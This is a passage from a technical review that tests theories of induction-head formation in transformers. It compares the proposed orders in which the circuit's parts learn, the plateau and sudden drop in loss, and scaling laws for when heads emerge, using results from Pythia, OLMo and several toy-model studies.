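In both Pythia 1B and OLMoE, the two kinds of head have the same formation date, but this is almost no evidence about their order. OLMoE had already met both criteria at its first public checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, the gap between checkpoints is 5.2 billion tokens, so if one kind of head had formed 205 million tokens before the other, a checkpoint would have had only about a 4% chance of falling between them.

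Only OLMo 1B shows an order, with induction apparently first, and the unequal head counts in the criteria could produce this order by themselves. Suppose previous-token heads and induction heads pass their thresholds at the same steady rate from the start of training, one of each kind every eight billion tokens. The third induction head then appears at 24 billion tokens and the thirtieth previous-token head at 240 billion. The criteria would date induction at a tenth of the token count for previous-token heads, even though both kinds were forming at the same rate.

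The actual dates differ by a factor of about five, though the gaps between checkpoints mean the true factor could be anywhere from about two to twelve. The criteria would therefore produce a difference of about this size even if neither kind of head tended to form first. This estimate rests on a crude assumption of a steady rate, and induction heads are naturally rarer, but it suggests that the comparison is weak evidence about the order of formation.

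In Xu's results, the date depends strongly on the number of heads required. Two of the three induction heads in the finished OLMo 1B pass the threshold by 10 billion tokens, but the three-head criterion is not met until 23 billion. The requirement of 30 previous-token heads also differs between models, because 30 is almost a quarter of Pythia 1B's 128 heads but only about an eighth of OLMo 1B's 256.

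Xu's screen finds all three of OLMo 1B's final induction heads together only at the last checkpoint, so at least one of the three heads used for the 23-billion date is not among the final three. Dates for the first heads and for the surviving heads can therefore refer to different circuits.

Comparing the earliest head of each kind at several equal thresholds would be fairer. In Pythia 1B, the two might still appear at the same checkpoint. Lee and colleagues' retrained Pythia-14M has denser checkpoints, so it would be better for detecting a short delay.

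### Removing the need for a previous-token head

Observing which head comes first cannot show whether one is holding the other back. Olsson and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the architecture so that an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. In their "smeared key" models, each head h mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(αʰ) kⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁

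The model learns the number αʰ, and the function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1.

In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now contains some of the key for B, so the query from the second B can match it and the head can attend to C without help from an earlier layer. But the key at the first B also contains some of the key for B, and with equal shares the head would attend to both positions equally. To attend mainly to C, it must learn a share σ(αʰ) close to zero, which is a single number rather than a whole attention pattern in another layer.

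Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, alongside ordinary models of the same sizes. The one-layer model with smeared keys showed the jump in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. The two-layer comparison tests whether the previous-token step affects timing, because ordinary two-layer models can also form induction heads. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the jump earlier than the ordinary one.

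This is good evidence that supplying information about the previous token speeds up formation. If the previous-token head were normally ready long before the rest of the circuit, supplying that information from the start should have made little difference. Olsson and colleagues write that in-context learning also formed earlier in larger models, but they present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models, with one training run each, so we shouldn't assume the same effect in a model with 16 layers.

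Smeared keys also remove two learning steps at once. In an ordinary model, a first-layer head must learn to attend to the previous token, and the induction head must learn to read that head's output. The earlier jump could be due to the removal of either step, or to every head in the model now being able to use previous tokens for other purposes.

More surprisingly, the result does not distinguish between the two theories, because both predict an earlier jump. Under Nichani's order, smeared keys remove the first step, so the induction head can start to strengthen sooner. Under Bietti's order, they remove the last step, so the circuit is complete as soon as the second layer can match tokens.

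A narrower intervention would be more informative. Researchers could make one first-layer head attend to the previous token from the start of training and train the rest of the model normally. The induction head would still have to learn to read that head's output. If induction heads formed about as early as with smeared keys, the main obstacle would be learning the previous-token attention pattern. If they formed hardly any earlier than in an ordinary model, the difficulty would be getting the layers to work together.

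### Testing the order in which the weights learn

Bietti's predicted order is about weight matrices, so we can't refute it from attention patterns alone. An induction head can have a low prefix-matching score even when its own weights have formed.

Hoogland and colleagues did measure one property of the weights over training. Their K-composition score shows how far the keys of a second-layer head read from the directions in the residual stream that a first-layer head writes to:

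K = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK combines the query and key matrices of the second-layer head, and W_OV combines the value and output matrices of the first-layer head. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, two unrelated matrices would score about 1/√256, or 0.06.

The scores of the future induction heads began to rise near the start of LM2, hundreds of millions of tokens before their prefix-matching scores did. The second layer was therefore learning to use the first before the induction circuit worked. This fits Bietti's order, in which the second-layer keys learn before the first-layer keys, better than it fits an algorithm that freezes the second layer.

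A high K-composition score does not show that the keys match the right tokens, because the score can also be high when the second-layer head uses the first layer's output for something else, such as memorised sequences. The future induction heads initially composed with other first-layer heads as well, and those scores fell in later stages. Hoogland and colleagues describe the composition as coming before any measurable change in attention patterns, but some first-layer heads were already attending more to the previous token in LM2, so the two changes may have overlapped.

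Olsson and colleagues used a measure that comes closer to isolating the matching step. For each head in their small models, they calculated how strongly its weights match the current token with the same token copied forward by an earlier head. They then scaled the result by how closely the earlier head resembled a perfect previous-token head. This scaling makes sense for detecting complete circuits, but it obscures the order in which the parts form, because keys that matched perfectly would still score close to zero until the previous-token head formed. Without the scaling, the measure could track the matching step separately from the previous-token head.

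Neither measure includes the output matrix, which Bietti's theory says must learn first. To test it, researchers would need a copying score for the output matrices of the future induction heads at successive early checkpoints. In a model without MLPs, they can form the matrix

M = U W_OV E,

where E turns tokens into vectors and U turns vectors into scores for the next token. Each entry of M is the amount by which attending to one token raises the score of another. A head that copies has large positive entries on the diagonal, since attending to a token raises the score of that same token. Olsson and colleagues characterise such matrices by their positive eigenvalues, which suggests the score

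C = Σλ / Σ|λ|,

where λ runs over the eigenvalues of M. If the eigenvalues were 3, 1 and −1, C would be 3/5, or 0.6. It is 1 if they are all positive, and close to 0 for a large random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues roughly cancel. The calculation is cheap because M has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the head has dimensions, which is 32 in Hoogland's model.

In a model with MLPs, such as Pythia, a token's vector has changed by the time it reaches a later head. Researchers could run such a model on random tokens, force the head to put all its attention on one position, and record how much the head's output raises the score of the token at that position compared with other tokens. The logit attribution that Aoyama and colleagues tracked instead uses the head's own attention, so it stays low while the head attends to the wrong position.

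The copying score covers only one of the three parts, so the full test needs three curves from the same run.

| Part of the circuit | What to measure at each checkpoint | Bietti's order | Nichani's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | Copying score | First | Complete from the start |
| Second-layer keys | Attention to the right position when the head receives perfect previous-token attention | Second | Last |
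| First-layer keys | Previous-token score | Last | First |

Bietti's order would be wrong for a given model if the previous-token score rose clearly before the copying score in several seeds. If copying came first, the order of the two sets of keys would show which theory fits better. All three curves might also rise together, which would agree with Bietti's finding that training both sets of keys at once seemed to help.

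An early rise in the copying score would not be enough to confirm the predicted order, because copying has other uses. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads are only one kind of copying head, and that even one-layer models learn to copy tokens into places where they plausibly fit. Researchers should compare the future induction heads with other heads in the same layer. If all of them learned to copy at the same time, the model may simply have been learning that words recur. To test whether induction depends on copying, researchers could freeze the output matrices of the future induction heads for the first part of training, as Bietti and colleagues did in their toy model, and see whether the keys could still be learned.

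Nobody appears to have published this test on a language model. Hoogland and colleagues measured composition, Xu measured attention and the variety of heads' outputs, and Olsson and colleagues tracked the matching step over training but not the output matrix. Hoogland's run would be a good place to start, since its model has no MLPs and its checkpoints are about a million tokens apart throughout LM2 and LM3.

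## Testing the predicted plateau and sudden drop against real loss curves

While a toy model learns an induction circuit, its loss typically stays high for a long time and then drops suddenly. The total loss of a language model falls throughout early training, with only a small bump when induction heads form, so the predicted plateau is wrong for total loss. The prediction of a sudden change is partly right, because the scores of individual heads and the loss on some repeated tokens do change suddenly, though much less sharply in some runs than in others.

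### Why the toy loss waits and then drops

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a transformer with two layers of one attention head each, followed by a small network that chose one of 32 labels. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item from the same class as one of the eight. To study how the circuit forms, Reddy used mostly sequences with new classes and random labels, so that the model had to look up the answer in the sequence.

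The model first learned that the answer was one of the eight labels it had just seen. Guessing among eight labels instead of 32 raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5% and lowers the loss from 3.47 to 2.08 nats. Progress during this phase was slow, though not completely flat. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. At the same point, the first-layer head began to attend to the previous token and the second-layer head to the correct label.

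To explain the jump, Reddy reduces the network to three numbers that all start at zero:

- β is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token.
- α is how strongly the second layer matches the target with the item that the first layer copied.
- ξ is how well the final classifier turns an attended label into a prediction of that label.

With N pairs in the sequence and L possible labels, the loss is

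loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)), where

z = ξ(eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N), z′ = ξeʸ / (eʸ + 2N) and y = αe^β / (e^β + N).

Here z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and z′ is its lead over labels that do not appear in the sequence. The second layer's attention to the correct label depends on y.

At the start, the gradient of ξ is −(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)), or −0.044 for eight pairs and 32 labels, so ξ starts to grow. The gradient of α contains the factor ξ, and the gradient of β contains both ξ and α, so neither attention layer has a gradient until the classifier starts to learn. Bietti and colleagues derived the same dependence for their three matrices, where the output matrix learns first and the previous-token head last.

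Once all three numbers are above zero, they speed up each other's growth. The fraction e^β / (e^β + N) is 1/9 when β is zero and approaches 1 as the previous-token head forms, so the same α becomes up to nine times as effective. A larger α increases the gradient of β, and this feedback produces the sudden drop in loss.

In Reddy's task, at least, the slow phase prepares the network for the sudden drop. Reddy tested this by including all the possible labels in every sequence, which removes the slow phase. Guessing among the labels present then gives no advantage, and the starting gradient of ξ is also zero. In a network with simplified attention, only two of six seeds learned the induction solution under this change, while the other four settled slowly into a worse one. The full network also became unreliable.

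Language models may not need that preparation. Some use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which is called weight tying. Reddy notes that this could make ξ positive from the start. Training two language models that differ only in weight tying would test the idea. If Reddy is right, the tied model should start copying attended tokens sooner, and its induction heads should form earlier.

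### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

A formula with three numbers does not show whether a trained network has the same three parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for these parts by experiment. Their sequences contain two labelled images, followed by another image from one of the two classes. There are five possible labels, assigned at random in each sequence. The loss of their two-layer transformer stalled at about 0.69 nats, where the model gave each of the two labels in the sequence a probability of one half. Accuracy then rose from 50% to 99.99%.

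The group forced one part of the computation to give its ideal result from the first step of training and let the rest learn normally, a method they call clamping. They used a network with a single active head in the second layer to keep the circuit simple.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
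| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | A plateau and drop of similar shape |
| All of layer 1 | Matching and output copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Output copying | Layer 1 and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Layer 1 and matching | Output copying | A smooth exponential fall |
| Layer 1 and output copying | Matching | A nearly exponential fall |

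A network learns matching or output copying smoothly when everything else already works. The plateau and drop appear when it has to learn several parts together. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: layer 1, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier explanations concentrated on the first two, and many researchers assumed that copying was easy.

The second row shows a toy version of the narrower intervention proposed above for language models, in which a first-layer head attends to the previous token from the start. Supplying only this attention pattern barely changed the shape of the curve, so learning where the first layer should attend cannot be the only cause of the plateau in this toy model.

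Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a product of three learned vectors. Single numbers show the same effect. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², so that gradient descent raises a at the rate

(1 − abc) · bc.

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or about 90 times as fast. When all three grow together from 0.1 to 0.9, the first quarter of the fall in loss takes about 85% of the time. The product abc stays tiny until all three have grown, so the loss can drop suddenly without any extra event to trigger it.

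### Deep models drop too

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) provides good evidence that the sudden drop does not occur only because toy models are small. Each input is a series of random vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model must predict the vector that follows that earlier one, up to a fixed transformation and some noise. Every vector is new, so the model has no pairs to memorise.

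In Gonon and colleagues' default two-layer transformer, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped and levelled off again. Previous-token and induction scores were near chance during the first plateau and rose together to almost 1 at the drop. The researchers also varied the depth from two to 32 layers and the context up to 1,024 vectors. Poor settings changed the timing or sharpness of the drop or stopped the model from learning, but whenever a model solved the task, both scores rose with the drop.

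Pythia 1B has 16 layers, so depth alone cannot explain why language models lack the plateau. The training data is a more likely reason, because only induction lowers the loss on this task.

Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token attention start early in a model trained on text, where it can also help to predict memorised sequences. In the Gaussian task, where it has no such use, it rose at the same time as the other head. This fits the suggestion that its other uses cause the early start in text, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

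Gonon and colleagues compare their drop to the one seen in language models. The comparison holds for the head scores, but the drop in a language model's total loss is much smaller.

### The induction bump

A training-loss curve normally falls more and more slowly, but at the induction bump it briefly steepens before flattening again. Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only stretch of training where the curve is not convex. They saw the bump in models of every size with more than one layer, including small models trained on a second dataset of only books, but not in one-layer models.

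They describe the bump's shape but don't give its height in nats. The rise to about 0.4 nats mentioned earlier is in their measure of in-context learning, so it isn't the bump's height. In the small models, the bump was also where the loss curve first separated from that of a one-layer model. Subtracting the one-layer curve could therefore give a rough estimate of the height, although a second layer may help with other things at the same time.

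To find out what changed, Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the log-probability that every checkpoint gave to each one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these numbers varied most. When they plotted training along the first two directions, the paths of models with more than one layer turned sharply while the heads were forming, but the path of the one-layer model did not. The bump so marks a change in what the models were getting better at, as well as a brief increase in how fast they improved.

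The loss curves of single tokens are closer to the toy prediction. In the Harry Potter passage described earlier, most of the changes in loss during the window were on tokens that had occurred several times. The loss fell dramatically on the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys". Olsson and colleagues rightly call this example anecdotal, since it is a single paragraph. It shows that sudden drops on repeated tokens occur, but not how common they are.

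### How averaging hides a drop

The total loss averages over every token, and most tokens gain little from induction. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose induction helps with 5% of tokens, and the loss on each of these falls by 2 nats while the heads form. The model then gives each of them about 7.4 times its earlier probability, but the average loss falls by only

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 nats.

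Now suppose the loss on the other 95% of tokens falls steadily, by 0.1 nats per billion training tokens, and that the heads take one billion tokens to form.

| Fall in loss (nats, illustrative) | Billion tokens before | Billion tokens while heads form | Billion tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that induction helps (5%) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other tokens (95%) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All tokens | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.095 |

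The first row has a plateau and a sudden drop, but the average loss falls throughout. Its slope roughly doubles for a while and then returns to its earlier value, which matches the brief departure from convexity that Olsson and colleagues describe. In the toy tasks, every prediction that counts towards the loss needs the circuit, so the whole loss curve would look like the first row.

Drops at different times would smooth the average loss further. When Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, the time of the drop depended on which head they kept. A large language model has many more heads, and if groups of them improve on different tokens at different times, the average loss curve could look almost smooth.

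This arithmetic shows only how a sudden drop could be hidden. If the same 5% of tokens improved gradually over ten billion training tokens, the average would fall by the same extra 0.1 nats, but more slowly. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can compare the loss at each checkpoint on two groups of tokens in ordinary text: those that complete an earlier pair, such as the second B in A B … A B, and first occurrences of equally common tokens. Under the toy mechanism, the first group's loss minus the second's should plateau and then drop suddenly. A steady decline in this difference from early in training would count against the mechanism.

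### What the bump can establish

The bump and the heads appear in the same window, but that alone does not show that the heads cause the bump. The smeared-key and deletion experiments described earlier strengthen the causal case in small models, but for the full-scale models the only evidence is timing.

Other abilities may form during the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues note that larger models have more heads available for other mechanisms that combine layers, and together these could account for more of the change than the induction heads do. We can't tell from the bump which contributed more, because it is a single feature of the average loss.

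The shared data order is a less serious worry, because the one-layer models saw the same documents in the same order and their loss curves had no bump. The text might still have affected when the deeper models changed.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a prefix-matching score rises steadily from 0 at 1 billion tokens to 0.8 at 5 billion. The full-scale models have checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, where the score would be 0.01, 0.23 and 0.66. In a series of 15 checkpoints this would look like a jump, even though the rise took up 80% of the first 5 billion tokens. The small models are much better evidence of a narrow window because their checkpoints are closer together.

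It would help to report how abrupt a rise is as a number. One simple choice is

R = t₉₀ / t₁₀,

where t₁₀ and t₉₀ are the token counts at which a score has completed 10% and 90% of its rise. A vertical jump has an R of 1. The steady rise in the example has an R of 4.6 / 1.4, or about 3.3. By such a measure, the change in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model may not be very abrupt, since the stage in which its prefix-matching scores rose lasted as long as all the training before it.

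### The retrained Pythia-14M

Lee and colleagues retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives the densest recent record of a Pythia model's training. They tested each checkpoint on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, and no two sequences shared any tokens. At each checkpoint, they let the weights drift slightly at random and recorded whether the losses on different sequences rose and fell together. If one mechanism predicts the repeated tokens in all the sequences, a small change that damages it should raise the loss on all of them at once.

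The link between the repeated halves of different sequences increased suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The link between their first halves did not change in this way, nor did the link between first and repeated halves. The scores of the future induction heads had just started to rise, while other heads stayed inactive. The sudden change therefore appears both in the heads' attention and in how the model predicts repeated tokens.

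Lee and colleagues had predicted that influence could peak in the middle of a transition. Suppose a share p of the slightly altered models has a working circuit and the rest do not. Losses on all the repeated tokens then differ between the two groups, which adds a term proportional to p(1 − p) to the covariance between those tokens' losses. This term is largest when p is one half. The observed peak fits this account, but a circuit that strengthens gradually and is easily broken by small changes might also produce a peak.

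Lee and colleagues plot the curves and call the increase in influence sudden, but they do not state how many steps the scores took to rise. Their checkpoints are close enough together to calculate R for each head, which would allow a direct comparison with toy models. Until someone reports those values, the run supports a sudden change only qualitatively.

The same group found a slower change on ordinary text. In the public Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to shift by step 128 (268 million training tokens) and kept strengthening for about 30,000 steps (63 billion tokens). A model can predict the second half of a repeated random sequence only from the first half, but in ordinary text it can also use grammar and memorised phrases. This may be why the change is less sharp in text, and it is a reason not to assume that the loss on every repeated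 token in text has its own sudden drop.

Even head scores do not always rise abruptly. In Lee and colleagues' reweighting experiment, the induction circuit of a 3-million-parameter transformer emerged gradually in the control run, and its score peaked at about step 9,000. The experiment also gives a rough test of the toy mechanism. Giving extra weight to repeated patterns for 500 steps made the scores rise sharply if the reweighting began at step 4,000 or 5,000, and heads formed as early as step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000. Reweighting in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented them from forming stably.

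The late acceleration makes sense if the attention layers receive a strong gradient only after other parts are in place. The early harm does not fit Reddy's reduced model, in which extra weight at the start should make ξ grow faster and the drop come sooner. If the harm recurs with other seeds, the toy mechanism is incomplete.

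## Testing predictions about when induction heads form

Toy models predict that induction heads take about four times as long to form each time the context length doubles. In language models trained on real text, the heads have mostly formed after fewer training steps when the context is longer. The quadratic law therefore doesn't predict when heads form in language models, but the mechanism behind it could still be right, because a longer context in real training also brings more text per step and more repeated phrases. Nobody seems to have varied the context length while keeping those fixed. The toy models' prediction that model size should hardly affect the timing has held up better.

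### Why the delay is quadratic in a toy model

The clearest prediction about timing comes from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich. In their task, each sequence contains N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items, whose label the model must output. Items and labels are random vectors with D entries, and the model has 28D² weights.

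The group proves that training can move these weights in only 19 directions, however large D is, if all the weights start at zero and every step uses the average gradient over all possible data. Rotating all the items together leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient is not biased toward any direction in item space. Each block of weights must therefore stay zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position. This reduces the 28,672 weights at D = 32 to 19 numbers.

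Only three of the 19 grow large, and they match the three numbers in Reddy's reduced model:

- c, for output copying (Reddy's ξ)
- m, for layer 2's matching (α)
- p, for layer 1's attention from each label to the item before it (β)

When the researchers trained only these three numbers, the circuit formed slightly sooner than when they trained all 19, so the other 16 do not seem to help.

The timing theorem covers this three-number version. Its loss is

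loss = 1 − 2c·s / (s + 2N − 1) + c²·(s² + 2N − 1) / (s + 2N − 1)², where s = exp(m·eᵖ / (eᵖ + 2N − 2)).

The fraction s / (s + 2N − 1) is layer 2's attention to the correct label, which starts at 1/(2N). If N is large and layer 1's attention is still spread out, gradient descent changes the three numbers at these approximate rates:

- c grows at (1 − c) / N
- m grows at c·eᵖ / (2N²)
- p grows at m times the rate of m

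As in Bietti's account, the output layer learns from an average of the whole context, which here dilutes the correct label by a factor of 2N. Matching is slower because both layers are still averaging, and each contributes a factor of 1/N, giving the N² in the second rate.

Muşat and colleagues say that a number has emerged when it passes ½. They prove that c always emerges first, after a time proportional to N, followed by m and then p, each after a time proportional to N². Solving the approximate rates gives times of about 0.69N for c, 0.96N² for m and 1.71N² for p. With 100 pairs and a learning rate of 1, these are 69, 9,600 and 17,100 units of time.

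The bound still holds, although a threshold of ½ is a weak definition of an induction head. With 100 pairs and p at ½, the last label puts only 0.83% of its attention on the matching item, compared with 0.50% if attention were spread evenly. No prefix-matching test would detect such a head. But under the same approximate rates, both attention patterns become sharp at about 2.5N², so the time would still be quadratic under a stricter definition.

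This theorem also strengthens the case for Bietti's order (output first, previous-token head last), because the three numbers train together and still emerge in that order. However, starting from exactly zero favours that order, as it does in Reddy's model.

Other assumptions limit what the theorem predicts for ordinary models. The final item always belongs to the last pair, all the input vectors are perpendicular, and no position can attend to itself. The group's experiments on context length kept the first two assumptions and trained only the three numbers, so they confirm the algebra but do not show that an ordinary transformer slows down quadratically. The theory also leaves out batch size, because every step uses the average over all possible data.

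### Measured delays on synthetic tasks

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, began with a problem that needs only one attention pattern. The input is a series of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last one. Their toy model learns the transformation and a separate attention score for each position. The two speed each other up, as the parts of Reddy's model do. The time the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

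t = (√d·T / 2) · ln(2ε√d·T).

Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to T and to the square root of d. Simulations of the toy model gave exponents of 0.99 for T and 0.49 for d, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

An induction circuit needs two attention patterns, so the group also trained four-layer transformers with MLPs on associative recall. Each sequence listed P pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of V, then repeated the first token of one pair, and the model had to give the second. The number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy followed

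steps = 0.55 · V^0.79 · P^2.25.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the steps by about 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary multiplied them by about 1.7. The exponent of 2.25 is close to the exponent of 2 in Muşat's theorem, although these experiments trained all the weights of full transformers.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the power is so high because each of the two attention patterns contributes its own power of the length, and these powers add together. Muşat's calculation shows this in the simplest case, but the measured powers do not quite match the expected sum. Transformers trained on the one-pattern task with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, had length powers of about 0.6 to 0.8 in the comparable settings, so two such patterns would give 1.2 to 1.6.

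The power also depends heavily on details the theory ignores. In a one-layer transformer on the linear task, the power was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam. It fell to about 0.3 when the relevant vector always appeared at the same position, so the model could find it by position alone. These results give little reason to expect a power of exactly 2 in any language model. The more general prediction is that the number of steps increases with context length if nothing else changes.

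### Batch and context size in language-model training

Aoyama and colleagues ran the main test on real text. They varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16 sequences, then varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context length fixed at 1,024 tokens. As before, the emergence point is the first knot of the prefix-matching curve.

Induction heads formed at an earlier training step with every increase in batch size, and with every increase in context size from 32 tokens up. They did not form at shorter contexts. Models with smaller batches or shorter contexts needed more steps but fewer tokens to form them. Forming heads at an earlier step did not always lead to a better model. At a context size of 1,024 tokens, the final validation loss was lowest with a batch size of 64, well below the largest tested.

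The table shows the six settings that the group trained with three seeds each. The group's own table appears to list base-10 logarithms of the step counts, so the observed values here are geometric means.

| Batch size | Context size | Observed emergence (steps) | Fitted law (steps) | Observed emergence (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 6,820 | 28 |
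| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 2,900 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 1,900 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 |

The fitted law comes from a linear regression on logarithms across 35 models: 29 that the group trained and six Pythia models. With batch size B and context size C, the number of steps U and the number of tokens N at emergence are

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

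N = U·B·C = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size multiplies the steps by 0.77 and the tokens by 1.55. Doubling the context multiplies the steps by 0.65 and the tokens by 1.30.

### How well the law fits

The law's predicted token counts correlate with the observed ones at r = 0.986. This is weaker evidence for the law than it looks, because both counts include the factor B·C. For the six settings in the table, a formula that predicted the same number of steps for every run would still produce token counts that correlate with the observed ones at about 0.98 on logarithmic scales.

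The law's accuracy in predicting *steps* for runs left out of the fit is a better guide. The group fitted the law five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the models. It explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the left-out models, averaging 85%. This is good for a formula with two variables, but individual errors can be large. At a batch size of 16 and a context of 2,048, induction heads emerged about 50% later than the law predicts.

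With the additional seeds, the three runs at that setting differed by only about 2%, so this error is not just noise. The seeds also show that doubling the context length has less effect at longer contexts. Each doubling multiplied the steps by 0.58 between contexts of 64 and 256, by 0.69 between 256 and 1,024, and by 0.89 between 1,024 and 2,048. The effect of batch size weakens too, with a factor of 0.67 per doubling from 16 to 128 and 0.92 from 128 to 512. A power law has a constant factor per doubling, so this one is best seen as an average over a flattening curve.

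The law has also been tested over narrower ranges than the paper claims. The models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, or roughly two orders of magnitude rather than "more than 3". Tokens per step range from about 500 to 2 million, which is between three and four orders of magnitude rather than five.

### Model size

Aoyama and colleagues say that model size does not affect when induction heads emerge. When they included the number of parameters in the regression, its estimated exponent was −0.003, which is almost no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13.

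The interval is consistent with a moderate effect of model size. For a model 100 times larger, it includes anything from 45% fewer steps to nearly 80% more. It might therefore be compatible with the finding by Olsson and colleagues that in-context learning formed earlier in larger models. The six Pythia models provide most of the range in size, and the gaps between their early checkpoints could hide a difference of several hundred steps.

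The toy models also suggest that model size has little effect on when the circuit forms. Muşat's equations include the number of pairs but not the dimension D, so a wider model of this kind should form its circuit at the same time. On the linear task, Zucchet and colleagues found that doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads lengthened it by about 12%. They did not tune the learning rate for each size, so even these small effects might not be due to size.

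The most successful timing prediction is therefore that model size does not affect when induction heads form, at least for models of 50 million parameters or more. This suggests that researchers can use a small model to estimate when the heads will form in a larger one trained with the same settings.

### Applying the law to Pythia

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context of 2,048, the law gives

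U = e^13.26 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 390 steps,

or 0.82 billion tokens. With unrounded powers, the result is about 409 steps, or 0.86 billion tokens.

Either date fits the range of 1.07 to 2.10 billion tokens found earlier for Pythia 1B's first threshold crossing. Yin and Steinhardt place induction heads in Pythia at around step 1,000, the upper end of that range. This does not contradict the law either, because their estimate is for the start of the rise.

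However, the agreement is weak support for the law because the fit included six Pythia models. Leaving out a fifth of the models at random would nearly always keep some Pythia models in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the law to the six settings with three seeds, which allows a stricter test because none of them is a Pythia model. The average of those fits, with powers of −0.470 for batch size and −0.589 for context size, predicts step 327 for Pythia, or 0.69 billion tokens.

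The flattening in the table suggests later emergence. If each further doubling of batch and context had the weakest effect seen so far, a model with Pythia's settings would reach its emergence point at about step 660, or 1.4 billion tokens. Predictions for Pythia therefore range from about 0.7 to 1.4 billion tokens, depending on the extrapolation. The public checkpoints are compatible with all of them, so they confirm the law to within a factor of about two, but we can't use them to tell which extrapolation is right.

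### Why longer contexts help in text

The results conflict with the toy models most clearly at a batch size of 16. Increasing the context length from 256 to 1,024 made induction heads form earlier, at 3,210 steps instead of 6,730. The quadratic delay predicted by the toy models would have pushed this to about 108,000 steps.

Part of the disagreement depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The longer context delayed the heads from 28 million to 53 million tokens, which matches the predicted direction. But a quadratic increase in steps, with four times as many tokens in each step, would have multiplied the token count by 64 rather than 1.9.

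Aoyama and colleagues argue that a longer context has three effects. The model sees more tokens at each update, natural text contains more repeated pairs within the context, and the right earlier token becomes harder to find because it is further away and competes with more tokens. The toy tasks isolate the third effect. They suggest that the first two outweigh it in ordinary language-model training.

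The law allows a rough check of this explanation. If the context length doubles while the batch size halves, the number of tokens per step stays the same, but the steps to emergence still fall by about 16%. Doubling the context at a fixed batch size multiplies the steps by 0.65. If extra tokens help equally whether they come from longer sequences or more sequences, they explain a factor of 0.77. The remaining factor of 0.84 must come from something else about long contexts that helps enough to outweigh the harder search.

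Repeated pairs are the obvious candidate explanation. In the group's web text, about 17% of tokens repeat an earlier token in a 64-token context, compared with 46% in a 1,024-token context. In the group's repetition experiment, more repetition went with earlier emergence, as expected, but the effect was not significant. The experiment had too few models to detect a modest effect, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

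The toy tasks also differ from language modelling in which predictions count towards the loss, and this may matter as much. In the toy tasks, only the prediction at the end of each sequence counts, so the model always has to search the full context. In language modelling, the prediction at every position counts. The first 64 positions of a 1,024-token sequence pose the same problem as a 64-token context, so a head can begin to learn there.

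Muşat's rates show how much this could matter. With k pairs in the context, matching grows at a rate proportional to 1/k². If the model were tested after every pair, and the loss averaged over all N tests, the rate would be proportional to

(1/N) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N²) ≈ 1.64 / N.

The delay would then grow roughly in proportion to N instead of N². This estimate ignores the other parts of the circuit, but it suggests that counting every prediction could by itself lower the exponent from 2 to 1. Doubling the context would still double the number of steps, so the other effects would have to account for any further reduction.

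### Signs of the opposing effect

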